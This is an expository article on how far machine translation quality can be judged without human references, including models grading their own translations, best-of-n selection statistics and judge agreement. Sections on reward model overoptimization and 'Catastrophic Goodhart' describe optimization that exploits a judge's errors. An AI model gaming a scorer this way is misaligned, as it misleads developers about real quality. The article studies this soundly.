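# How far a model's judgment of its own outputs can be trusted without outside references: evidence from machine translation

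## How translations are scored with and without a reference

Having people rate machine translations is slow and expensive, so researchers have developed two kinds of automatic score. Reference-based scores compare the output with a trusted translation of the same text, while quality estimation uses only the source text and the output. Large language models can both translate and grade translations, so a model can also grade its own work. Developers now use such grades to choose between candidate translations, to train models and to decide which passages a person needs to check. How far the grades can be trusted depends first on what information goes into them.

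### One sentence scored three ways

Take the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" and two English candidates:

- A: "I don't speak Spanish!"
- B: "None of us speaks Italian."

The Italian and candidate A are an example from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports on a contest between automatic scoring methods at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. Candidate A gets the speaker and the language wrong, while candidate B is a little free but correct.

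A reference is a trusted translation of the same source, usually made by a person. Here it might be "We don't speak Italian." The simplest reference-based scores count shared wording. BLEU, the best known, measures what share of the short word sequences in the output also occur in the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short. Two of the four words in A ("don't" and "speak") occur in the reference, side by side, but only one of the five words in B ("Italian") does, so the wrong translation scores higher. Such errors partly cancel out over thousands of sentences, and newer reference-based methods compare numerical representations of meaning, which gives B a better chance.

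In quality estimation, the judge, meaning whatever produces the score, receives only the Italian source and its English translation. It can mark A down only if it can connect "parliamo" with "we" and "italiano" with "Italian". Without a reference, it has to rely on its own knowledge of the two languages.

Self-assessment is quality estimation in which the model that produced the translation, the generator, also judges it. Most language models pick their words partly at random, so a model might translate "italiano" as "Spanish" by chance. It may well catch that error when it rereads the sentence. But if the model has learned the wrong meaning for a word, it will use the same wrong meaning when it grades. Current models are unlikely to have this problem with "italiano", but it is more likely with rare words and small languages.

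### What human ratings look like

Researchers test all these judges against human ratings, which they mostly collect with one of two protocols. In the first, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained annotators mark every error in a passage and label its category, such as accuracy or style, and its severity. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set the weights that most later work follows: 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. An annotator who marked "I" and "Spanish" in candidate A as major errors and the exclamation mark as minor punctuation would give it a score of 10.1, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 25 is worst. Other papers write the same penalties as negative numbers. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best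 combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart.

The second protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), drops the categories. Annotators mark major and minor errors and then give the passage a score from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, print these examples from English to German:

| English source | German output | Problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
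| (PERSON2) Yeah, so just know like- | Ja, also weißt du einfach | The speaker label is missing | 86% |
| I've entered the burrata dimension. | ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben. | The verb means "put in", as one enters data | 70% |
| Not like other tomb raider games | Nicht wie andere Gräberüberfäller Spiele | The name of the game comes out as a literal phrase | 35% |
| All collards, kale, chard is transplanted. | Alle Kohlköpfe, Grünkohl, Schmalz sind verpflanzt | Collards have become cabbages, and chard has become lard | 17% |

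The burrata sentence shows why ESA has annotators score translations directly. One misread verb made two German words wrong, so the annotator marked it twice, and a formula that counts errors would penalize it twice. Such a formula also penalizes longer texts more, so a passage written out twice with the same mistakes would get double the penalty. Lavie and colleagues give candidate A an illustrative score of 25%.

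Human raters disagree widely about the same translation. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate the same English–Japanese output twice. Under standard ESA, two annotators' scores differed by 15.9 points on average, and an annotator who rated the same translation again changed the score by 5.9 points. Clearer guidelines, a coarser scale and a written description of each band on the scale reduced the gap between annotators to 13.4 points. WMT (2026) adopted the revised protocol, cESA, for that year's contest.

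Human scores also depend on who does the rating. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators rate English–German translations from 2020 using MQM, the three human translations took the top three places out of ten. WMT's own raters had ranked one of those three last. Some of the disagreement between an automatic judge and human raters therefore comes from noise or error in the human ratings.

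### From confidence estimation to prompted models

Human ratings can train the judges as well as test them. For most of its history, quality estimation has used these ratings for training.

Work on scoring translations without a reference began under the name "confidence estimation". In *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004) looked for ways to tell whether a system's output was correct, for whole sentences and for single words. They worked with Chinese–English data from a 2003 evaluation and found that they first had to propose several definitions of "correct", because the word has no obvious meaning for a translation.

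WMT's *Shared Task* (2012) on quality estimation, the first of its series, gave researchers a common dataset of translations from English to Spanish by one system. Professional translators scored each translation from 1 (incomprehensible, must be translated again from scratch) to 5 (needs little or no editing). Participants could train on these scores, the reference translations and the corrected versions, but at test time they received only the source texts and the system's translations.

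Later metrics applied the same approach with neural networks. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) describes COMET-QE, from 2021, as a model that learns to predict human scores from a multilingual language model's internal representation of the source and translation. Its successor, *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022), is still a standard baseline. Google's *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) made the reference optional by training one model to accept a source, a reference or both. Its training data also included artificial examples of known weak spots, such as fluent text unrelated to the source. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes three forms of the next version: one for quality estimation, one for use with references, and a hybrid. The reference-based form scored slightly better than the hybrid,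 but the hybrid became the main entry because some of the test languages had no references.

The last step was to drop special training. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, asked GPT models to score translations from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). Their prompt, GEMBA, has two versions that differ only in whether they include a human reference. Models before GPT-3.5 gave useless answers. GPT-4 ranked translation systems better than any judge entered in the previous year's contest, with or without the reference.

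### Testing a judge on passages and on systems

That success was at the system level, where a judge is tested on whether it ranks whole translation systems as people do. A system's score is the average over all its passages. At the segment level, the judge is tested on whether it scores single segments (sentences or short stretches of text) as people do, which is much harder. In Kocmi and Federmann's data, about 60% of the scores that GPT-4 gave without a reference were exactly 95. With their full distribution of scores, two passages drawn at random would tie about 40% of the time. Averages over some two thousand sentences still separated the systems, because better systems received 95 more often. Such a judge is much less useful for deciding which of two particular sentences needs checking.

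Two measures of agreement turn up constantly. Pearson correlation expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line: 1 means perfectly, 0 means no such relation, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises. Pairwise accuracy is cruder. It takes every pair of systems and counts how often the judge and the human raters put the same one ahead:

pairwise accuracy = pairs ordered as people order them ÷ all pairs

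Pearson correlation and pairwise accuracy can give different impressions of the same judge. Suppose people give three systems average scores of 80, 75 and 60, and a judge gives them 90, 91 and 70. The Pearson correlation is high, at 0.96, mostly because the judge and the people agree that the third system is much worse. Pairwise accuracy is only two out of three, because the judge swaps the best two systems, so a buyer relying on it to choose between them would pick the wrong one. However, pairwise accuracy counts a swap between two nearly equal systems as much as a gross mistake. WMT25 therefore used a soft version, which compares how certain we can be that one system beats another based on the judge's scores with how certain we can be based on the human scores. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, lists soft pairwise accuracy for systems again in 2026, and a variant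 of Pearson correlation for segments.

Hard sources tend to get bad translations, so a judge scoring individual segments can correlate fairly well with human scores just by recognising hard sources. To expose this, Lavie and colleagues included a baseline that scores from the source alone. They also compared each translation only with other translations of the same source, so that recognising hard sources no longer helps.

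### How far the judge stands from the generator

The judges in this history differ in how closely they are related to the model they grade. The distance matters because a close relative is likely to have learned the same things wrongly. From nearest to farthest:

| Judge | How it scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The generator's own probabilities | Average probability that the model assigned to the pieces of its output | UvA-MT at WMT25 |
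| The generator, prompted as judge | Asked for a score, as in GEMBA | Claude 4 on Claude 4's translations |
| A model of the same family | Prompted in the same way | Command A on its translation version, CommandA-MT |
| An unrelated model | Prompted in the same way | GPT-4.1 on Claude 4's translations |
| A judge trained on human ratings | Predicts the rating from source and output | CometKiwi |
| A judge given a reference | Compares the output with a trusted translation | BLEU, MetricX-25 with a reference |

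The first two rows are self-assessment, and both have been used in practice. The UvA-MT team entered one model in WMT25 as both translator and judge, using the likelihood of the words as its score. Lavie and colleagues note that the model therefore graded its own output. They also prompted twelve language models as judges, including Claude 4, which was one of the WMT25 translators whose work Zouhar and colleagues had people rate.

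The rows are ordered by how independent the judge is of the generator, not by accuracy. A word count against a reference is fully independent, yet it still gave the higher score to "I don't speak Spanish!" A judge can also belong in two rows. MetricX-25 learned from human ratings, but it is built on Google's Gemma 3 12B, the same model that UvA-MT started from, so when it scores UvA-MT's translations, it is both a trained outside judge and a model related to the generator. Even "unrelated" models are never entirely unrelated, since models from different companies learn from much of the same public text.

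Professional translators wrote the WMT25 references from scratch. For 2026, WMT announced references made by correcting machine output or by generating translations automatically and selecting among them. These references may keep some tendencies of the system that drafted them, which would make them less clearly independent of machine translation.

### Two senses of "without references"

CometKiwi scores translations without a reference, but Rei and colleagues first trained it on 657,000 examples, each with a source, a translation, a reference and a human score. In the next stage of training, they removed the references and kept the human scores. Every score CometKiwi gives therefore depends on what it learned from hundreds of thousands of human judgments.

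A judge can work "without references" in a weak sense, meaning it receives no reference when it scores, or in a strong sense, meaning it also was never trained on human judgments of translation quality. The overview of entrants that Lavie and colleagues compiled has one column for whether a judge uses references and another for whether its training was supervised. CometKiwi is reference-free but supervised, while the current version of GEMBA is reference-free and unsupervised. BLEU needs a reference but isn't trained on human judgments.

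Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *UScore*, apply a stricter standard still. They also count parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their human translations, as supervision, and they built a judge without it. The judge starts with a rough measure of similarity between sentences in two languages and uses it to search unpaired text for sentences that seem to match. It uses those matches to improve the measure and to train a translation system, whose output then stands in for references. The judge beat three supervised competitors on four of five datasets. The standard can be slightly looser for self-assessment, though. A generator has almost always learned from human translations already, so they give it no new information for grading, whereas human ratings of translations do.

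By this standard, a prompted language model can only be presumed reference-free in the strong sense, because WMT publishes its references and ratings, and the companies that train the large models rarely disclose whether their training data included them. Kocmi and Federmann could support the presumption with dates, since OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of its models' training data and the test sets appeared in December 2022. Few later studies of commercial models can show as clear a gap between the end of the training data and the release of the test set.

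Good results from CometKiwi show that a judge can score translations without a reference if it has been trained on enough human ratings. They leave open whether a model that nobody has corrected can tell its own good translations from its bad ones. The ratings also become outdated. CometKiwi's first 657,000 came from the 2017 to 2019 contests, before language models were used for translation and introduced new faults, such as wordy additions and answers in the wrong language.

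## The argument that a reference-free judge is a second translator

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that scoring without references has a problem that better training data can't remove. Newer human ratings could bring a judge like CometKiwi up to date, but a judge that is given only the source and the output still has the same information as a translation model. Using it therefore amounts to grading one translator with another. They conclude that researchers should not rely on such judges to decide whether translation or summarisation systems are getting better.

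### The formal argument

Deutsch and colleagues describe a translation model as a function θ that gives every possible output y a number for a given source x. To translate, a search procedure looks for the output with the highest number:

f(x) = the y that maximises θ(x, y)

A reference-based judge M also needs the human reference y\*, which the model never sees while it translates. A reference-free judge does without it:

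reference-based: M(x, y, y\*)

reference-free: M(x, y)

The reference-free judge has the same form as θ, so we can treat it as a translation model too and look for the output it scores highest:

g(x) = the y that maximises M(x, y)

Finding that output may take far too long, but it exists, and it defines what a perfect score means. Deutsch and colleagues draw several conclusions from this. Developers can search for high-scoring outputs while translating, since the search needs no reference. Systems that resemble the judge's underlying model will score well. A translation that is better than the judge's top-scoring one can't score higher and will usually score lower.

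### A hangover becomes a cat

For one judge in their experiments, the equivalence is literal. Prism-src, which Thompson and Post (2020) introduced in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, is a translation model that learned from 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages. To use it as a judge, they give it a finished translation and record how probable it finds each token (a word or part of a word), given the source and the tokens before it. The score is the average logarithm of those probabilities over the T tokens of the translation:

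Prism-src(x, y) = (1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log p(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁, x)]

A score of 0 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and lower scores mean that it gave the translation's tokens lower probabilities. An ordinary translation search with the same model finds something close to the model's top-scoring output.

Deutsch and colleagues ran that search on the German sentence "Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater." "Kater" can mean a hangover or a cat. The human translation, "But he is not ill, he only has quite a hangover", scored −1.6. The search's output, "But he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat", scored −0.4. If the logarithms are natural, these scores correspond to a typical token probability of about 20% for the human translation and 67% for the search's output.

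Their other example is the idiom "mit Mann und Maus", literally "with man and mouse", which means using everything available. A word-for-word English version scored −0.4 and the human translation −4.8. This example is weaker evidence, because the human translator also left out the name of the opposing team, Mainz, and a good judge might deduct points for that. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of meme translation, cites work from the same year in which quality estimation still favoured literal versions of idioms.

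### Searching for high scores

To see how far scores would rise, Deutsch and colleagues used the outputs from WMT's 2019 contest, which cover 18 language pairs with 10 to 20 systems each. COMET-QE can't write translations, so they had Facebook's system from that contest produce several candidates for each sentence and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. From German to English, the chosen translations scored 0.478 on COMET-QE, 38% above the best submitted system's 0.347.

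Reference-based scores did not rise to match. The translations from these searches often scored at or below the average of the submitted systems on BLEURT, a trained judge that compares an output with a reference. Deutsch and colleagues found the same with summaries of news articles. They built summaries by repeatedly adding whichever sentence of the article most raised the score from QuestEval, a reference-free judge. QuestEval generates questions from the article and from the summary, then checks how many can be answered correctly from the other text. On one of two datasets, these summaries scored among the worst on ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a human summary.

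Human writing often scored badly even against systems that had not been optimised for the judge's score. From German to English, Prism-src scored only one submitted system below the human translations, and QuestEval scored nearly all the summarisation models above the human summaries. COMET-QE had less of this bias. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this is because it learned from human ratings, including ratings of human translations, while Prism-src learned to translate from much the same kind of data as the systems it scored.

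They acknowledge that nobody rated the outputs of these searches, which is an important weakness. A fair comparison would have required people to rate all the other systems' outputs again, which was too expensive, so they used reference-based scores instead. Those scores can fall simply because a good translation uses different words from the reference. The cat is clearly wrong, but the experiments don't show how much of the rise to 0.478 was real improvement.

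Evidence from readers now supports the claim about human writing. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, had 15 avid readers compare published English translations of recent novels with versions by a team of AI agents. The readers chose the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages, while every automatic judge favoured the machine version. The gap between readers and automatic judges may be wider than usual, because the agents had revised their work until automatic reviewers found no major problems. Novels are also an extreme case, since so much depends on style.

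### Using the top-scoring output as a reference

A pseudo-reference is a machine-made text that takes the place of a human reference. Deutsch and colleagues used each judge's top-scoring outputs as pseudo-references and scored the submitted systems against them with reference-based methods. They then correlated these scores with the judge's own scores for the same systems. If the two agree closely, they argue, the judge is in effect measuring how much each system's output resembles its own. The average correlations for translation were high:

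| Judge | Compared using BERTScore | Compared using BLEURT | Compared using BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism-src | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| COMET-QE | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words, gave the highest correlations. Some failures don't show in the averages. For Prism-src from French to German, the correlation was 0.82 with BERTScore but only 0.16 with BLEURT. QuestEval's best average was 0.88.

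These correlations have another possible explanation. If a judge ranks systems fairly well and its top-scoring translations are decent, good systems will get high scores from the judge, and their translations will also resemble the pseudo-references, because good translations of a sentence tend to resemble one another. The two sets of scores would then agree even if the judge gave no undeserved credit for that resemblance. Repeating the comparison with an unrelated system's translations as the pseudo-references would show how much of the 0.95 is specific to the judge's own output.

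Comparing outputs with the judge's own translation can even work better than asking the judge for a score. In *LLMs Are Not Scorers*, Cui (2025) had small language models translate each source themselves, then measured how similar other translations were to theirs. For Gemma-7B on Nepali–English, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.56, up from 0.33 when the model scored translations directly. But of the four models that Cui tested both ways, only two improved on all five language pairs, and the other two got worse on several.

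### A perfect judge has the same form

The formal argument alone does not prove that a reference-free judge is biased, because it would prove the same of careful human raters. If a bilingual expert who never makes a mistake scores translations by reading them with the source, those scores are also a function M(x, y), and the highest-scoring translation is the best one. Human raters using ESA also work without a reference.

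The equivalence holds for good and bad judges alike. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training language models from human preferences, contains a related theorem. Any function that scores answers can be rewritten in terms of a language model's probabilities, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The theorem does not require the scores to be good.

Whether a judge is biased depends on its errors. We can write its score as the true quality q plus an error e:

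M(x, y) = q(x, y) + e(x, y)

Suppose that translation A is better than translation B. The judge will still put B first if its errors favour B by more than the difference in quality:

e(x, B) − e(x, A) > q(x, A) − q(x, B)

We can therefore conclude that a judge favours systems similar to itself only if we know that its errors are large compared with the differences it has to detect, and that they tend to raise those systems' scores. Both conditions depend on how the judge was built and which systems it scores.

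Thompson and Post had already found some evidence on the size of the errors when they compared Prism-src with a version of the same model that scored against a human reference. The reference helped significantly in every language pair except German–Czech. That was also the only pair in which their model translated better than the best submitted system, with a BLEU score of 21.8 against 20.1. It did so because the contest's German–Czech systems had learned without any paired translations. From Chinese to English, where the reference did help, their model was about 19 BLEU points behind the best system. They concluded that a judge needs a reference mainly for systems that translate better than it does. One language pair is limited evidence, but the conclusion fits the expectation that a weak translator will miss what makes a stronger one's translations better.

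### Does the judge overrate its relatives?

Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested much the same worry in *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, a year before Deutsch and colleagues published. They asked why anyone with a model that scores translations reliably would not use it to translate. One answer is that the model may be too large or slow. Another is that a model may be able to recognise when a translation is better than any it could write.

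Among Prism-style judges of three sizes, average correlation with human scores for whole systems rose from 0.81 for the smallest to 0.88 for the largest, which was statistically tied with BLEU at 0.91. Yet the largest model's own translations ranked around the middle or lower for most of the languages checked. Human raters had found significant differences between the systems in 885 pairs. The judge ordered 88% of these pairs correctly, compared with 87% for BLEU, but it also put more of them in the wrong order (61 compared with 37). A stronger translator did make a better judge. A contest-grade English–German system reached a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for the original-size multilingual model.

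A language model can be very good at recognising correct answers and still be unable to produce them, as an experiment outside translation shows. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The model's score for a route depended on how much training had raised that route's probability. On new networks, it scored valid routes above invalid ones 99.3% of the time but could not produce a single valid route. Razin and colleagues also prove that this kind of judge can be accurate even if training makes correct answers only a fixed number of times more likely. An answer that becomes 20 times more likely may still be very rare. Their proof doesn't apply to Prism-src, which scores an output by the probability itself. Prism-src's top-scoring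 outputs are therefore close to what it would write.

To test whether their judge favoured translations like its own, Agrawal and colleagues identified the submitted systems whose outputs were closest to and farthest from the judge's own translations. A biased judge would rank the closest system higher than human raters do and the farthest one lower. Their judge sometimes ranked each system too high and sometimes too low, so they found no evidence of a strong bias. They suggest this is because their multilingual model translated differently from most of the submitted systems, so even the closest system's output may not have been very similar to its own.

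Deutsch and colleagues reply that their high correlations demonstrate a bias, and that Agrawal and colleagues only failed to find that it harmed the rankings. Bias in this sense is a much weaker criticism, because if a judge's top-scoring translation is excellent, scores that follow resemblance to it may be entirely fair. A buyer choosing between two systems needs to know whether resembling that translation raises a system's score more than its quality justifies, which requires comparing the scores with human ratings. Agrawal and colleagues made that comparison, though with only two systems per language pair and probably none closely related to the judge.

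A clearer case of undeserved credit comes from WMT's 2026 contest. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate each document, then built pseudo-references from the translations that reference-free judges chose. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the chosen translations. When they scored the contestants by overlap with this set, GPT-5.5 came first, but human raters placed it eighth.

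### What remains when the judge is stronger

Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free scores as a diagnostic, for example to flag translations that may need editing, and paying for human references to measure progress. They accept that some questions, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, don't obviously need a reference. They don't know whether an automatic judge could avoid the problem on those questions.

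Their claim that reference-free judges penalise better translations depends most on the judge being a weak translator. Prism-src translated worse than many of the systems it scored. If a judge's top-scoring translation is better than anything the systems produce, translations closer to it will usually be better, so resemblance is a reasonable measure of quality. Strong judges also seem to gain less from a reference. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports only small and inconsistent changes in agreement with human raters when Gemini 3 Flash received one. References still helped a little with culture-specific expressions in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026).

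The 2026 pseudo-references support a less sweeping view than Deutsch and colleagues take. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems against pseudo-references and against human translations, using the passages that had both. The resulting rankings agreed almost equally well with the human ranking, with Kendall correlations (1 means an identical order) of 0.83 for the pseudo-references and 0.82 for the human translations. They tested only one scoring method, which counts shared character sequences, in six language pairs. So machine-made references can rank a whole field well and still score a system too highly if it helped to write them.

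The quality of those pseudo-references depended on which translator the judge picked. Human raters scored selections from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro within two points of the strongest contestants on the 100-point ESA scale, but selections from a specialised open model scored 14 to 17 points below those contestants. MetricX-24, the judge that led the selection, evidently did not detect a difference that was obvious to people.

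Developers can exploit strong judges too. Any judge that makes mistakes will overrate some outputs, and a search for high scores tends to find those outputs, as later experiments with selection and training confirm. A stronger judge overrates fewer outputs, but developers become more likely to find one as they search more widely.

A judge stronger than the systems it scores is also not always available. When a new model translates better than all earlier ones, every other model that could judge it is a weaker translator. In self-assessment, the judge is as good a translator as the generator. Its judgments can still be useful if recognising a good translation is easier than writing one, as the results of Agrawal and colleagues suggest. Even then, it can't usefully judge the translation of words whose meaning it has learned wrongly.

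## What statistics allow one to conclude without ground truth

The harm a judge's errors do depends on their size, how often very large ones occur and what they correlate with. Simple statistics can measure each of these, but only by comparing the judge's judgments with ground truth, meaning the true quality of each output or a human rating that stands in for it.

### Picking the best of n outputs

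As before, we can write a judge's score S as true quality Q plus error E:

S = Q + E

Suppose a model translates one sentence n times and a developer keeps the translation with the highest score. The calculation is easiest if the quality Q and the judge's error E are independent and normally distributed. If quality has a standard deviation σ_Q of 3 points on a 100-point scale and the error has a standard deviation of 4, the scores have a standard deviation σ_S of √(9 + 16) = 5, because the variances of independent quantities add. The correlation ρ between score and quality is σ_Q/σ_S = 3/5 = 0.6.

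Let m_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For n = 100 it is about 2.5. The winner's score is on average this many standard deviations above the mean:

score gain = m_n × σ_S

Quality accounts for 9/25 of the variance in scores, which is ρ². With independent normal variables, it also accounts for that share of any score's distance from the mean:

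quality gain = ρ² × score gain = ρ × m_n × σ_Q

Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 candidates raises the score by 12.5 points (4.2 standard deviations of quality) but raises quality by only 4.5 points (1.5 standard deviations). So 36% of the apparent gain is real, and the other 8 points are scoring errors in the chosen candidate's favour.

| Candidates | Score gain | Quality gain | Quality gain with a perfect judge |
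|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 9.7 |

In this model, a wider search never lowers translation quality. Selecting with the judge always achieves 60% of the gain possible with a perfect judge, and the judge's scores always overstate the actual gain almost threefold. However, the relevant correlation is among candidates for the same sentence, where recognising hard sentences does not help.

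Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the same formula for reward models, which are judges trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. They tested such judges using a large reward model in place of human raters. As they searched harder for answers the judges scored highly, the large model's ratings of those answers first rose and then fell. Independent normal errors can't produce a fall, so the judges' errors must have violated the assumptions.

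A larger study fits the normal model better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that gains behaved much like those from using noisy comparisons to choose among normal draws. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It also caps the gain at an amount that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons the judge learned from. Taken literally, doubling the cap for a judge trained on a thousand comparisons would require about a trillion. However, this study also used a large model in place of human raters, so neither experiment could reveal mistakes that the large model shared with the judges.

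### When a few errors are enormous

Large errors are very rare in a normal distribution. An error above four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one above two, and each further doubling reduces the probability by a larger factor. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability falls much more slowly as errors get larger. With a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error might make it only eight times rarer, however large it already is.

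*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting outputs that score above a threshold, assuming that quality and error are independent. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the quality's, the expected quality of the selected outputs approaches the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, their expected quality rises without limit.

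If errors are normally distributed, an extreme score most likely reflects high quality combined with a fairly large error, but if they are heavy-tailed, it most likely reflects a single enormous error and is almost no evidence of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* is named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that how strongly the law applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. With power-law errors, the measure can even become negatively correlated with the goal.

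Kwa and colleagues mainly studied training, in which developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour while they train it to score highly. With heavy-tailed scores, a model can reach any average score at almost no penalty by very rarely producing an output with an enormous score. Picking the best of n outputs is less vulnerable to this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for one class of heavy-tailed scores, the selected output's expected score can grow only slowly with n.

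Real judges' scores may not have heavy tails. When Kwa and colleagues applied the reward model Starling to 16,000 texts written by a language model, its scores looked roughly normally distributed, though its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They suspect that the fall Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depend on quality.

A fixed scale of 0 to 100 rules out enormous scoring errors, but it doesn't necessarily prevent errors from changing which output is selected. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that picking the highest score depends only on the order of the scores. Converting unbounded scores to a fixed range without changing their order therefore leaves the same output in first place.

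### When errors depend on quality

Errors can do great damage even if they are normal and average zero at every level of quality. Suppose that 90% of a model's translations deserve 80 points and 10% deserve 60. The judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points on the good translations and 10 on the bad ones, perhaps because it saw few such failures in training. Its scores have a correlation of 0.85 with quality, which sounds excellent. The chance that the top-scoring candidate is a bad translation is roughly:

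| Candidates | Chance that the winner is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 94% |

Ten thousand candidates include about a thousand bad ones, and the highest-scoring of those gets about 92, while the highest-scoring good translation gets only about 88. A developer who tested the judge with 100 candidates would see a small improvement and no sign of this problem.

Gui and colleagues prove in general that if errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on quality, a wide enough search ends at the quality level where the spread is largest. If that level is below average, the search does worse than picking at random.

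They also checked 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers to each question. In six of them, the answers with the top eighth of scores were worse than average. All six involved writing code, and in the worst case, picking the highest-scored of the 32 answers gave 17 percentage points fewer correct programs than picking at random. Such failures seem uncommon in small searches, but none of the tasks was translation, and we can't tell from 32 answers what would happen with thousands.

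Self-assessment adds another danger, which is that the judge may overrate exactly those translations that the generator gets wrong. Quality and error are then negatively correlated. If we call their correlation c and keep both distributions normal, the quality gain becomes:

quality gain = m_n × (σ_Q² + c × σ_Q × σ_E) / σ_S

The score's variance σ_S² changes too, to σ_Q² + σ_E² + 2c × σ_Q × σ_E. With the earlier standard deviations of 3 and 4 points and 100 candidates, the quality gain drops from 4.5 points at c = 0 to 2.1 points at c = −0.5. At c = −0.75 the gain is zero, even though the score still rises by 6.6 points. If the correlation is even more negative, selection makes the translations worse.

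If the German word "Kater" means "hangover" in a sentence, a model that treats "cat" as its only meaning may still write "hangover" in a few candidates by chance. When the same model grades the candidates, it will mark those correct ones down. If all the candidates use "cat", selection does no harm, but every score is too high.

### Agreement is not accuracy

A developer can't do these calculations from the scores alone. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5, quality might have a standard deviation of 3 and error one of 4, or the other way round. The scores would look the same, but 36% of the gain would be real in the first case and 64% in the second. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016) makes the general point that, without assumptions, unlabelled examples aren't enough to determine any model's error rate, because the correct answers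 could be anything.

An obvious remedy is to ask a second judge and see whether the two agree. Suppose two judges decide whether translations are acceptable, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of translations (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68%. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on 100%, though each is still right only 80% of the time. If they never err on the same translation, they agree on only 60%, but this pair is the most useful of the three because they are right whenever they agree.

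Disagreement between two judges is more informative than agreement because, on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least their rate of disagreement. For example, two judges who disagree on 32% of cases can't both be more than 84% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this limit to build an alarm. If a user requires each judge to be at least 90% accurate and the two disagree on more than 20% of cases, at least one must fall short, so the alarm is never false. However, it never goes off for judges who always agree, even if they are always wrong.

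### Estimating accuracy without answers

With three judges and the right assumptions, agreement does reveal accuracy. Suppose that the judges' errors are independent and that each judge is as likely to be wrong about a good translation as about a bad one. If judges 1 and 2 have accuracies a₁ and a₂, and agree on a share g₁₂ of cases, then:

2g₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1)

Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 68% of cases, each product is 0.36, so each 2a − 1 is 0.6 and each judge is 80% accurate. This is the right answer, obtained without checking any translations. The equations also allow a solution of −0.6, which would make every judge 20% accurate. To rule it out, we have to assume that the judges do better than chance.

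The best-known method of this kind comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often observers make mistakes in patient records when the true entries are unavailable. The method can start from a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each observer gives each wrong answer. It then re-estimates the correct answers, giving more weight to the observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It can handle more than two possible answers and observers who err more often in one direction.

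The method assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know the correct answer, one judge's mistake tells us nothing about whether another judge made it too. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) writes this assumption out for judges i and j and correct answer Y:

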